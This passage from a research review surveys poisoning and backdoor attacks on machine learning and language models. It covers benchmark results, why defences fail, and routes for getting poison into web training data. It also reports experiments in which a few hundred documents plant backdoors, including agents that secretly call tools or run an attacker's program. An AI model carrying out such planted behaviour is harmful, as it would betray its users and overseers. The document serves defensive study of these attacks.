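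The defences show a similar split. Li and colleagues tested six of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against backdoors that made the model either refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. The table gives the average attack success rate across the five data-poisoning attacks.

| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Answering harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
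| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing parts of the network) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changed decoding (how the model picks its words) | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen (checking words against a second model) | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW (training the layers to be more consistent) | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The figure of 84.2% comes from Li and colleagues' main experiments. Their defence table gives 96.1% instead, but the five values behind that figure are identical to those for a different task, sentiment classification, which suggests a copying error. With the corrected figure, five of the six defences made practically no difference to harmful answers. Li and colleagues think fine-tuning may weaken the safety training that makes a model refuse. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested a defence only on forced refusals would be far too optimistic about it. The seventh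 defence, which used a language model to spot prompts with a trigger, also performed poorly.

Preference data, which compares answers, needs its own tests. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two attacks on 22 language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The first attack rewrote some preferred answers to mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. The second swapped the preferred and rejected answers to make the model worse in one respect, such as honesty. Both added "What do you think?" to the request as a trigger, so both are backdoors despite the benchmark's name. Ordinary users might also type that sentence and set off the backdoor by accident.

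For the first attack, the benchmark measures

attack success = f_trigger − f_clean

stealthiness = 1 − |f_no-trigger − f_clean|

Here f_trigger and f_no-trigger are how often the poisoned model mentions the chosen name with and without the trigger, and f_clean is how often a model trained on clean data mentions it. If the clean model mentions Tesla in 1% of its answers, and the poisoned model mentions it in 60% with the trigger and 2% without, attack success is 59 percentage points and stealthiness is 99%.

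With 3% of the data poisoned, average attack success ranged from below 1 point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. The choice of name mattered as much as the choice of model. In Llama-2-7b, attack success was 96 points for "Trump" and 4 for "Tesla". A test with one model and one name could therefore greatly overstate or understate the danger of preference poisoning. Fu and colleagues also found that the effect extended to triggers absent from the poisoned data, so removing every example with a known trigger phrase might not be enough.

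Benchmark results conflict on whether larger models are easier to attack, so size alone is a poor reason to skip testing a model. Reese and colleagues conclude from *BackdoorLLM* that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. This is true of BadChain. On a set of school mathematics problems, it produced the attacker's exact wrong answer 9% of the time in the smallest Llama-2 model and 39% in the largest, probably because a model must be able to follow a chain of reasoning before a false step can mislead it. But BadEdit slanted the opinions expressed by GPT-2, a small model, over 90% of the time and had no clear effect on the larger Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *PoisonBench*, average attack success for the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the one with 14 billion weights, then fell to 54 in the largest. For Llama-2, it dropped from 67 points at 7 billion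 weights to 12 at 13 billion.

*ELBA-Bench* (2025) adds attacks on language models that are adapted with less compute, either by fine-tuning only a small part of the weights or without any fine-tuning. The attacks that involve no fine-tuning overlap with attacks through the prompt, such as BadChain.

### Testing language models with prompts

Tools such as garak, PyRIT and HarmBench test language models by sending them prompts and scoring the answers. Like evasion libraries, they test a model that has already been trained, so they reveal a backdoor only if a prompt is close enough to the trigger to activate it.

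Results from Li and colleagues show what a tester might otherwise see. Li and colleagues sent harmful requests to four models before and after planting backdoors, and measured how often each model complied. The figures for backdoored models are averages over the five data-poisoning attacks.

| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
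| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 34.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 36.0% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

For Llama-2-13B-Chat, a test without the trigger would give almost the same score before and after the attack. The backdoored Mistral model would look safer than the original. Only Llama-2-7B-Chat became noticeably worse, and a tester would need the original model's score to see the change. The triggers had little effect on the original models, so the high rates in the last column come from the planted backdoors rather than from persuasive prompts.

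A tester could use a prompt-based tool that includes known triggers to confirm a suspected backdoor. But measuring the effect of poisoned data requires training a model on it, as Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues did.

### How far the claim holds

The table below counts training-time attacks and the defences against them. "None listed" means that the documentation, paper or survey used for that row mentions none. Developers may have added or removed attacks since the dates shown.

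| Software | Type | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoors | Defences | Models that these attacks target | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | Evasion library | None listed | None listed | None listed | None | April 2024 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | General library | 4 | 7 | Yes | Classifiers, image generators | May–June 2026 |
| SecML | General library | Yes | None listed | None listed | Three simple kinds of model | June 2022 |
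| AdvBox | Mainly evasion | Toy problem | Toy problem | None listed | Toy problem | June 2022 |
| Armory | Evaluation framework | 1 | 3, plus 4 for object detectors | Yes | Image and speech classifiers, object detectors | October 2022 |
| TrojanZoo | Backdoor suite | None listed | 8 | 14 | Image classifiers | February 2022 |
| BackdoorBench | Backdoor suite | None listed | 20 | 32 | Image classifiers | July 2024 |
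| BackdoorLLM | Backdoor suite | None listed | 8 | 7 | Language models | May 2025 |
| PoisonBench | Backdoor benchmark | None listed | 2 | None listed | Language models | 2025 |

Some robustness toolkits, such as Foolbox, leave out poisoning and backdoors, but ART covers both for image classifiers, with roughly one training-time attack for every four evasion attacks. The largest backdoor collections, and all the language-model backdoors in the table, are in separate software that a developer has to find, install and learn in addition to an evasion toolkit.

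## Software design, cost and measurement as reasons for the gap

Four explanations could account for why many robustness toolkits contain only evasion attacks. Stated as premises, they are:

1. The first libraries appeared before backdoors became a major research topic, and they kept the scope they started with.
2. Their code expects a finished model and an input, whereas a poisoning test needs a dataset and a training procedure.
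3. A poisoning test takes far more computation, because the tester has to train the model again.
4. Evasion has a standard test and poisoning does not, so poisoning results are harder to interpret.

Developers of evasion libraries have confirmed only part of the first premise. They say their software is for measuring adversarial examples, and one team described poisoning as a possible later addition. Researchers who build poisoning software complain about awkward configuration, long computations and results that nobody can compare, but they are describing their own work, so we can only infer that the same problems kept poisoning out of libraries such as Foolbox. Doubts about whether real attackers can reach the training data may also have played a part.

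### Release history

Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) presented *AdversariaLib*, which they believed was the first open-source library for testing machine learning against deliberate attacks. It contained one attack, a gradient-based evasion method from 2013. They wrote that it was easy to extend with more sophisticated attacks, such as poisoning, and hoped that a community of users would help.

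CleverHans also dates from 2016, and its stated purpose was to benchmark vulnerability to adversarial examples. Foolbox followed in July 2017, a month before *BadNets*, so neither library could have included that attack at launch. Both reflected what most researchers were working on. *secml* (Melis, Demontis et al., 2019) says that research on attacks boomed only after the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks.

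ART came out in April 2018, after *BadNets*, but at first it mainly covered evasion. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced ART's first backdoor defence that August. The defence groups training images by the activity they cause inside the network and looks for groups that seem manipulated. IBM's developers acknowledged that ART's existing features mostly addressed evasion, and argued that AI security had to cover both threats. The same release added two more evasion attacks, including projected gradient descent.

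| Date | Release or paper | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines | Poisoning |
| 2016 | AdversariaLib paper | Evasion, with poisoning as a possible addition |
| 2016 | CleverHans 1.0.0 | Evasion |
| July 2017 | Foolbox | Evasion |
| August 2017 | *BadNets* | Backdoors |
| April 2018 | ART | Mostly evasion |
| August 2018 | ART 0.3.0 | Mostly evasion, plus a backdoor defence |
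| August 2019 | SecML | Evasion and poisoning |

Timing can't explain why AdversariaLib leaves out poisoning, however. Biggio, one of its three authors, had published the poisoning attack on support vector machines in 2012. The library's worked example attacks a support vector machine trained on MNIST digits, the same kind of model and data as in the poisoning paper. Cinà and colleagues date the first indiscriminate poisoning to 2006, so poisoning attacks on simple models already existed when each library in the table was written.

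Timing also doesn't explain why older libraries never added poisoning attacks. Melis and colleagues showed that it could be done when they built SecML, taking many of its evasion attacks from CleverHans and adding their own poisoning code. CleverHans's developers had invited people to contribute the latest attacks since the first version, and by version 4.0.0 they had extended the library to three machine-learning frameworks. Version 4.0.0 was still the latest release in April 2026, and the library's stated purpose had not changed.

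The narrow scope may simply be deliberate. Foolbox's developers define a model's robustness as

R = average over x of ρ(x)

ρ(x) = min over δ of d(x, x + δ), such that x + δ is an adversarial example

where d measures the distance between the original and altered inputs. R is therefore the average size of the smallest change that fools the model. Nobody can normally find the exact minimum, so the developers recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. Every new evasion attack can improve the estimate of R. A poisoning attack can't, because R describes a model whose weights are already fixed. On this definition, a library without poisoning attacks is doing its whole job, although its users may still read "robustness" more broadly.

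### A model and an input

In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues write that the library's attacks "take a model, and an input, and return the corresponding adversarial example". For most attacks, the user sets a few options and calls the `generate` function. Users must supply their own test data.

A poisoning test also needs a training set, a poisoning rate and code that trains the model, none of which fits a function that takes one model and returns altered inputs.

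The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox handles the mismatch with two methods. Its evasion attacks have a `generate` method, which takes inputs and returns altered versions of them, while most of its poisoning attacks have a `poison` method instead. The inputs and outputs of the poisoning attacks differ considerably from one attack to another, although the documentation describes these attacks as having a common interface.

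| Attack in ART | What the user supplies | What the user gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' backdoor | Images and target labels | Images with the trigger, and their new labels |
| Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger | A dataset | Only the altered images, and their positions in the dataset |
| Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching | Target images, the labels the attacker wants, and the training set | Poisoned training samples and the original labels |
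| Adversarial Embedding, through a separate method called `poison_estimator` | Training data and labels | A trained classifier with a backdoor |

A program could run every evasion attack in a loop and treat them much alike, but for poisoning attacks it would have to handle each of these outputs differently. In the first three cases, it would also have to train the model before it could measure anything.

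Armory automates these steps on top of ART, but its developers acknowledge problems with the result. The settings for an attack may be spread across three sections of a configuration file, and some fields look as if someone copied them from file to file without checking whether they were needed. Armory also ignores the section for choosing metrics when it runs a poisoning test. ART sometimes raises an error if the user sets the poisoning rate to 0, so users who want an unpoisoned control run have to turn poisoning off with a different setting.

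Armory's poisoning tests can also exceed the memory of a smaller graphics card, especially with audio, because they usually hold very large arrays of data in memory and one training method converts the whole dataset at once. Users can set Armory to pass the data in batches instead, but training is then slower. Ordinary training code also works in batches, so the failure comes from how these tools handle data rather than from poisoning itself.

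The early libraries already trained models, which weakens the interface explanation. AdversariaLib's main script splits a dataset into training and test sets, trains a classifier on each training set, attacks it and stores the results. A poisoning attack would only have had to act between the split and the training. CleverHans includes adversarial training, and its training function can minimise the average of the losses on clean and attacked inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code plants a backdoor in much the same way. CleverHans's developers would have needed to supply the trigger and the attacker's labels, but not a new kind of training.

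The design of these libraries therefore explains why poisoning didn't fit their existing functions, but not why their developers never wrote a second kind of function, as ART's developers did.

### The cost of retraining

Suppose a tester runs projected gradient descent for 40 steps on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the test takes 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 passes in each direction.

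Suppose the tester also wants to know how easily poisoned data would plant a backdoor in the same network. Training on 50,000 images for 200 epochs, or full runs through the training set, takes 10 million passes. Testing five poisoning rates, with five random starts at each rate, needs 25 training runs, or 250 million passes. This is 625 times as many as the evasion test, not counting any work needed to create the poison.

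In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark for poisoning attacks and limited most tests to 100 trials because each trial requires training a classifier again. They call this number a compromise between thoroughness and practicality. At 200 epochs per trial, 100 trials on CIFAR-10 require passing an image through the network a billion times. They ran only 25 trials when training from scratch on TinyImageNet.

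A small number of trials makes the results imprecise. If an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

At a success rate of 50%, ten trials give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and 100 trials give 5. Saha and colleagues had reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10. In an evasion test, every image is a trial, so 10,000 images reduce the standard error to 0.5 points without any retraining. In a targeted poisoning test, halving the standard error means training four times as many models. A backdoor test needs fewer models because each one can classify many triggered images, but measuring how much the result varies between training runs still requires several.

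The figure of 625 depends on comparing a thorough poisoning test with a light evasion test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a heavier evasion test, AutoAttack. At its full budget, AutoAttack makes 19 runs of 100 gradient steps on each image, followed by up to 5,000 queries that need no gradient. A single poisoned training run takes fewer passes than that.

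| Test on CIFAR-10 | Approximate passes | Compared with 40-step evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of projected gradient descent, 10,000 images | 400,000 | 1 |
| 25 fine-tuning runs, 40 epochs on 2,500 images | 2.5 million | 6 |
| One training run from scratch, 200 epochs | 10 million | 25 |
| AutoAttack at full budget, 10,000 images | 69 million | 173 |
| 25 training runs from scratch | 250 million | 625 |

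The AutoAttack row counts each query as a full pass, which overstates the computation the queries need. The gradient steps alone come to 19 million passes. The fine-tuning row uses the settings from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, in which the victim retrains only the last layer. Those passes also take less computation, because backpropagation skips the fixed layers.

Fine-tuning is therefore an affordable way to test some attacks, though the results are weak evidence about a model trained from scratch. Stored backdoored models, such as those from Wu and colleagues and TrojAI, let a researcher test a detector without training anything, but they can't be used to test how a developer's own training pipeline would respond to poisoned data.

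Some developers already accept using much more compute for training to resist evasion. One run of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about as much compute as eleven ordinary training runs.

Computation is a more serious obstacle when comparing many attacks and defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) used more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful experiments on backdoor defences. The whole project used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet runs reached time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Still, the average successful experiment took only about an hour and a half. Computing demands can explain why broad benchmarks are rare, but they are a weaker reason for a toolkit to offer no poisoning test at all.

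### Poisoning results that change with the setup

A tester with enough computing power still has to decide what to measure. Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated the original tests of four attacks, with randomly chosen images and 100 trials per attack. Success rates ranged from 69% for Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger backdoor to 92% for Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision. Schwarzschild's group then changed one part of each setup at a time.

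With the training method most developers use and random flips and crops of the images, feature collision's success rate dropped to 51%. The success rate of the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space, dropped from 88% to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded as little as 18% of the time on a ResNet-18. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, feature collision worked 7% of the time.

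They also found that the poisoning rate is a poor measure of an attacker's strength. When they kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates did not rise or fall consistently. Two papers that both report "1% poisoned" may therefore describe attacks of very different difficulty.

Their benchmark fixes these choices. It assigns the target and starting images at random but reproducibly, so every attack faces the same cases, and limits changes to 8 levels per pixel. In the fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, the attacker controls 25 of 2,500 images. The victim fine-tunes a network trained on CIFAR-100, which avoids the overlap between datasets in earlier experiments. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker controls 500 of 50,000 images. The attacker always has access to a ResNet-18. In tests where the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, the victim uses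 two other networks.

| Attack | Original setup, recreated | Fine-tuning, known model | Fine-tuning, unknown model | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |
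| Correct-label backdoor (Turner) | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (Saha) | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 0% |

The first four columns of results are for CIFAR-10. When the victim model trained from scratch, the success rates of the four attacks with recreated setups fell from between 69% and 92% to below 3%. Three of these attacks were designed mainly for fine-tuning, so this test was harsher than their inventors intended. Turner and colleagues' attack is a better comparison because it was built for training from scratch and used 500 poisoned images in both setups, but its success rate still fell from 86% to 1%.

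These figures don't show that backdoors are harmless, because the limit of 8 levels per pixel also applies to the trigger in the training images, which rules out the visible patches in *BadNets*. The ranking of the attacks also changes from test to test. Gradient matching was by far the best attack on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope beat it on TinyImageNet. A toolkit that offered only one of them could make the same training method look safe or vulnerable, depending on which one it included.

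### The standard test for evasion

AutoAttack leaves the tester with few such decisions. The tester supplies a model, labelled images and a limit on how much each image may change, and AutoAttack fixes the other settings or adjusts them automatically.

Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps and halve the size when fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. One version uses cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a model is extremely confident, making the attack fail and the model look robust. The other avoids this problem by using a loss that compares the differences between the model's class scores and is therefore insensitive to their overall scale.

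The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds, which protects against the failure of a single method. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 of the models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, not as proof of robustness. By 2022, RobustBench was using AutoAttack to publicly rank more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not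 cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack, citing its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks.

But developers can build a library without a standard test. CleverHans and Foolbox appeared three or four years before AutoAttack, when evasion results were also unreliable. Papernot and colleagues gave this problem as a reason for building CleverHans. A high score might mean that a model was robust or that the tester had written a weak attack, and shared code would help to tell which. A library of poisoning attacks could have served the same purpose, so the lack of one may have contributed to poor measurement as well as resulting from it.

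### Whether later benchmarks have closed the difference

Shared benchmarks have closed part of the gap for backdoors in image classifiers. Wu and colleagues attributed the lack of a unified benchmark to the variety of experimental settings and the difficulty of implementing and reproducing earlier methods. Their BackdoorBench offers shared code, stored models and a public ranking. *BackFed* (2025) is a similar benchmark for backdoors in collaborative training, with fixed datasets, threat models and measures for both images and text.

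Researchers have been slow to settle on a common test. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full-scale ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dated from 2021. Abad and colleagues also object that BackdoorBench evaluates only 12 defences, but its July 2024 version has 32.

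In experiments by Abad and colleagues, several defences worked well on MNIST or CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet only Metasift both stopped the backdoors and left the model accurate. They also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times with the same settings. For more than half the defences, the attack success rate varied widely between runs, so a paper that reports a single run could be wrong about whether a defence works. They recommend that researchers agree on a list of baseline results and publish rankings against it.

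Evaluation is less standardized for poisoning attacks without a trigger than for backdoor attacks. As late as September 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* argued for comparing representative attacks under a common protocol.

A developer can run AutoAttack on their own model and get a score for that model, whereas BackdoorBench ranks defences on shared datasets and networks. A developer who uses other data or trains differently can't assume that BackdoorBench's results carry over. To get an equivalent score for poisoning, they would have to poison their own data and train on it.

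## Whether attackers can realistically reach the training data

A toolkit developer could defend leaving out poisoning attacks on practical grounds. Anyone who can send a model an input can try evasion, but a poisoner has to get material into somebody else's training set. Perhaps attackers rarely manage this, would control too little of the data to matter, and have hardly ever tried. The developers of the evasion libraries discussed earlier did not give this as their reason, but if the argument is right, the omission does users little harm whatever caused it.

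### What practitioners worry about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They asked which of eleven attacks would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoors. Only two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose physical ones such as altered road signs. (The published counts add up to 29, so one of them must be wrong.) Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models.

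These answers are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic". Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked high partly because people remembered the chatbot Tay, which one financial company mentioned. They also suggest that physical attacks ranked low because few of the organisations had cars or drones. The list may also have confused people. Four organisations chose backdoored models and none chose attacks on the supply chain, although the interviewers had illustrated both with the same paper.

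The interviews do count against one version of the argument, that toolkits leave out poisoning because their users don't care about it. In this sample, poisoning and backdoors together received seven times as many votes as adversarial examples. Many security analysts also assumed that platforms such as TensorFlow had already been tested against attacks, so they might not notice what a toolkit leaves out.

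In a later, larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 practitioners and found that their prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how threatened they felt. This is a reason to be careful with any ranking of fears, including the one above. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. Every threat model applied to some practitioners, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have in reality. This partly supports the sceptics, although the criticism also applies to evasion research.

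### Getting data into a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to tamper with public datasets without breaking into anyone's computer. One, which they call split-view poisoning, exploits the way datasets such as LAION-400M are distributed. LAION-400M is a list of captions and web addresses for about 400 million pictures, which each developer downloads later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what developers download from it, even though the people who compiled the list saw a harmless picture. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures, at about $60.

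The other method, frontrunning, targets collections that copy a changing website at predictable times. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo a malicious edit quickly, but an edit made just before the copy remains in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

Both methods have fairly simple fixes. The people who compile an image list can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and developers can discard any picture that no longer matches. The maintainers of several datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. For Wikipedia, the recommended fixes were to make the timing of copies less predictable or to leave time for volunteers to undo bad edits. However, a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since it was listed, so it doesn't protect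 against a page that was malicious when the crawler first visited it.

Wikipedia is also a very small part of what language models read. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They therefore studied a much wider opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in training data:

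P(include) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4%. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the software that extracts plain text from pages. Dolma 3's filters then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) suggests that an attacker's comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of pages.

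At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. The 190,000 pages include the 96.6% that have no comments. If an attacker could skip those, and every remaining comment section were open, about 6,300 attempts would be enough. But the estimate ignores spam filters and moderators, because the researchers didn't post anything on live websites. They also tested only one set of data filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.

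The same study found that text in automated web advertisements almost never reaches training data, because browsers load the advertisements after the page and the crawler saves only the page.

Attackers' access to fine-tuning data is harder to judge because companies usually collect it privately. An attacker might join a contracting firm that writes or labels examples, but researchers have studied this route much less than the poisoning of web pages.

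### How many documents an attacker needs

Until recently, researchers mostly measured an attacker's strength as the percentage of the training data they could poison. For a large language model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

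They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

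The backdoor was simple. After a trigger phrase, the model should produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the model's output with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

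With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would have needed if the threshold were 0.1% of the training data, a figure from earlier research. It uses the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

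| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Larger models would be safer if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because the attacker's work would grow with the dataset. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, the work stays the same, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to post them.

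The linear classifier used earlier suggests why clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor. Clean examples without the trigger don't change its weight v, however many there are. A language model has no single weight v, so this is only an analogy.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required more examples only when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one step, however many poisoned examples it contains.

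Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

### Whether a small number can do serious harm

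The 250-document result is about making models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish, tested just after pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 analysis of attacks on AI agents, accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, lists the same open questions in its summary.

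Another obstacle for attackers is that post-training, such as instruction tuning, might erase a backdoor planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't test realistic post-training, but the backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training their Pythia models on clean text.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poison was designed to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model ran the attacker's program in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The success rate was about the same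 after each stage of post-training, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

Allowing 32 attempts makes the figure more alarming than a single-attempt rate would be. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

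The number of documents is a bigger difference. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts for each. That was a single training run, and runs vary a lot. With about 500,000 documents, the run used for comparison succeeded on 20.0% of requests, while the average of three runs was 10.5%. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage.

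Fine-tuning experiments from 2026 mostly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they disagree on how many an attack needs. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the backdoor made an agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied poisoned examples that make a model leak its private training data, and found that 100 of them stayed about as effective when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

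| Experiment | Training stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining only | Gibberish | 100 | Failed at all four sizes |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining only | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at all four sizes |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Pretraining, then clean post-training | Running the attacker's program | 2,500 | 1.4% of requests, one run |
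| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Same | Same | About 500,000 | 10.5% of requests |
| Hu and colleagues, file path | Same | Same | About 500,000 | 92.7% of requests |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Secret tool call | Fewer than 750 | Never worked |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Secret tool call | About 1,000 or more | Often worked |

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour, the trigger and later training, so 250 isn't a universal threshold. The finding that extra clean data offers little protection against a backdoor has held up.

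For poison without a trigger, the percentage still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison damages a model's handling of clean text. They found

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. This doesn't conflict with the 250 documents, because Halder and colleagues measured general damage and not a backdoor. An attacker who wants to ruin a whole model has to compete with all the clean data, at least roughly. The constants change with the model's size and the length of training, so the formula can't say exactly how much a given number of documents would do to a larger model.

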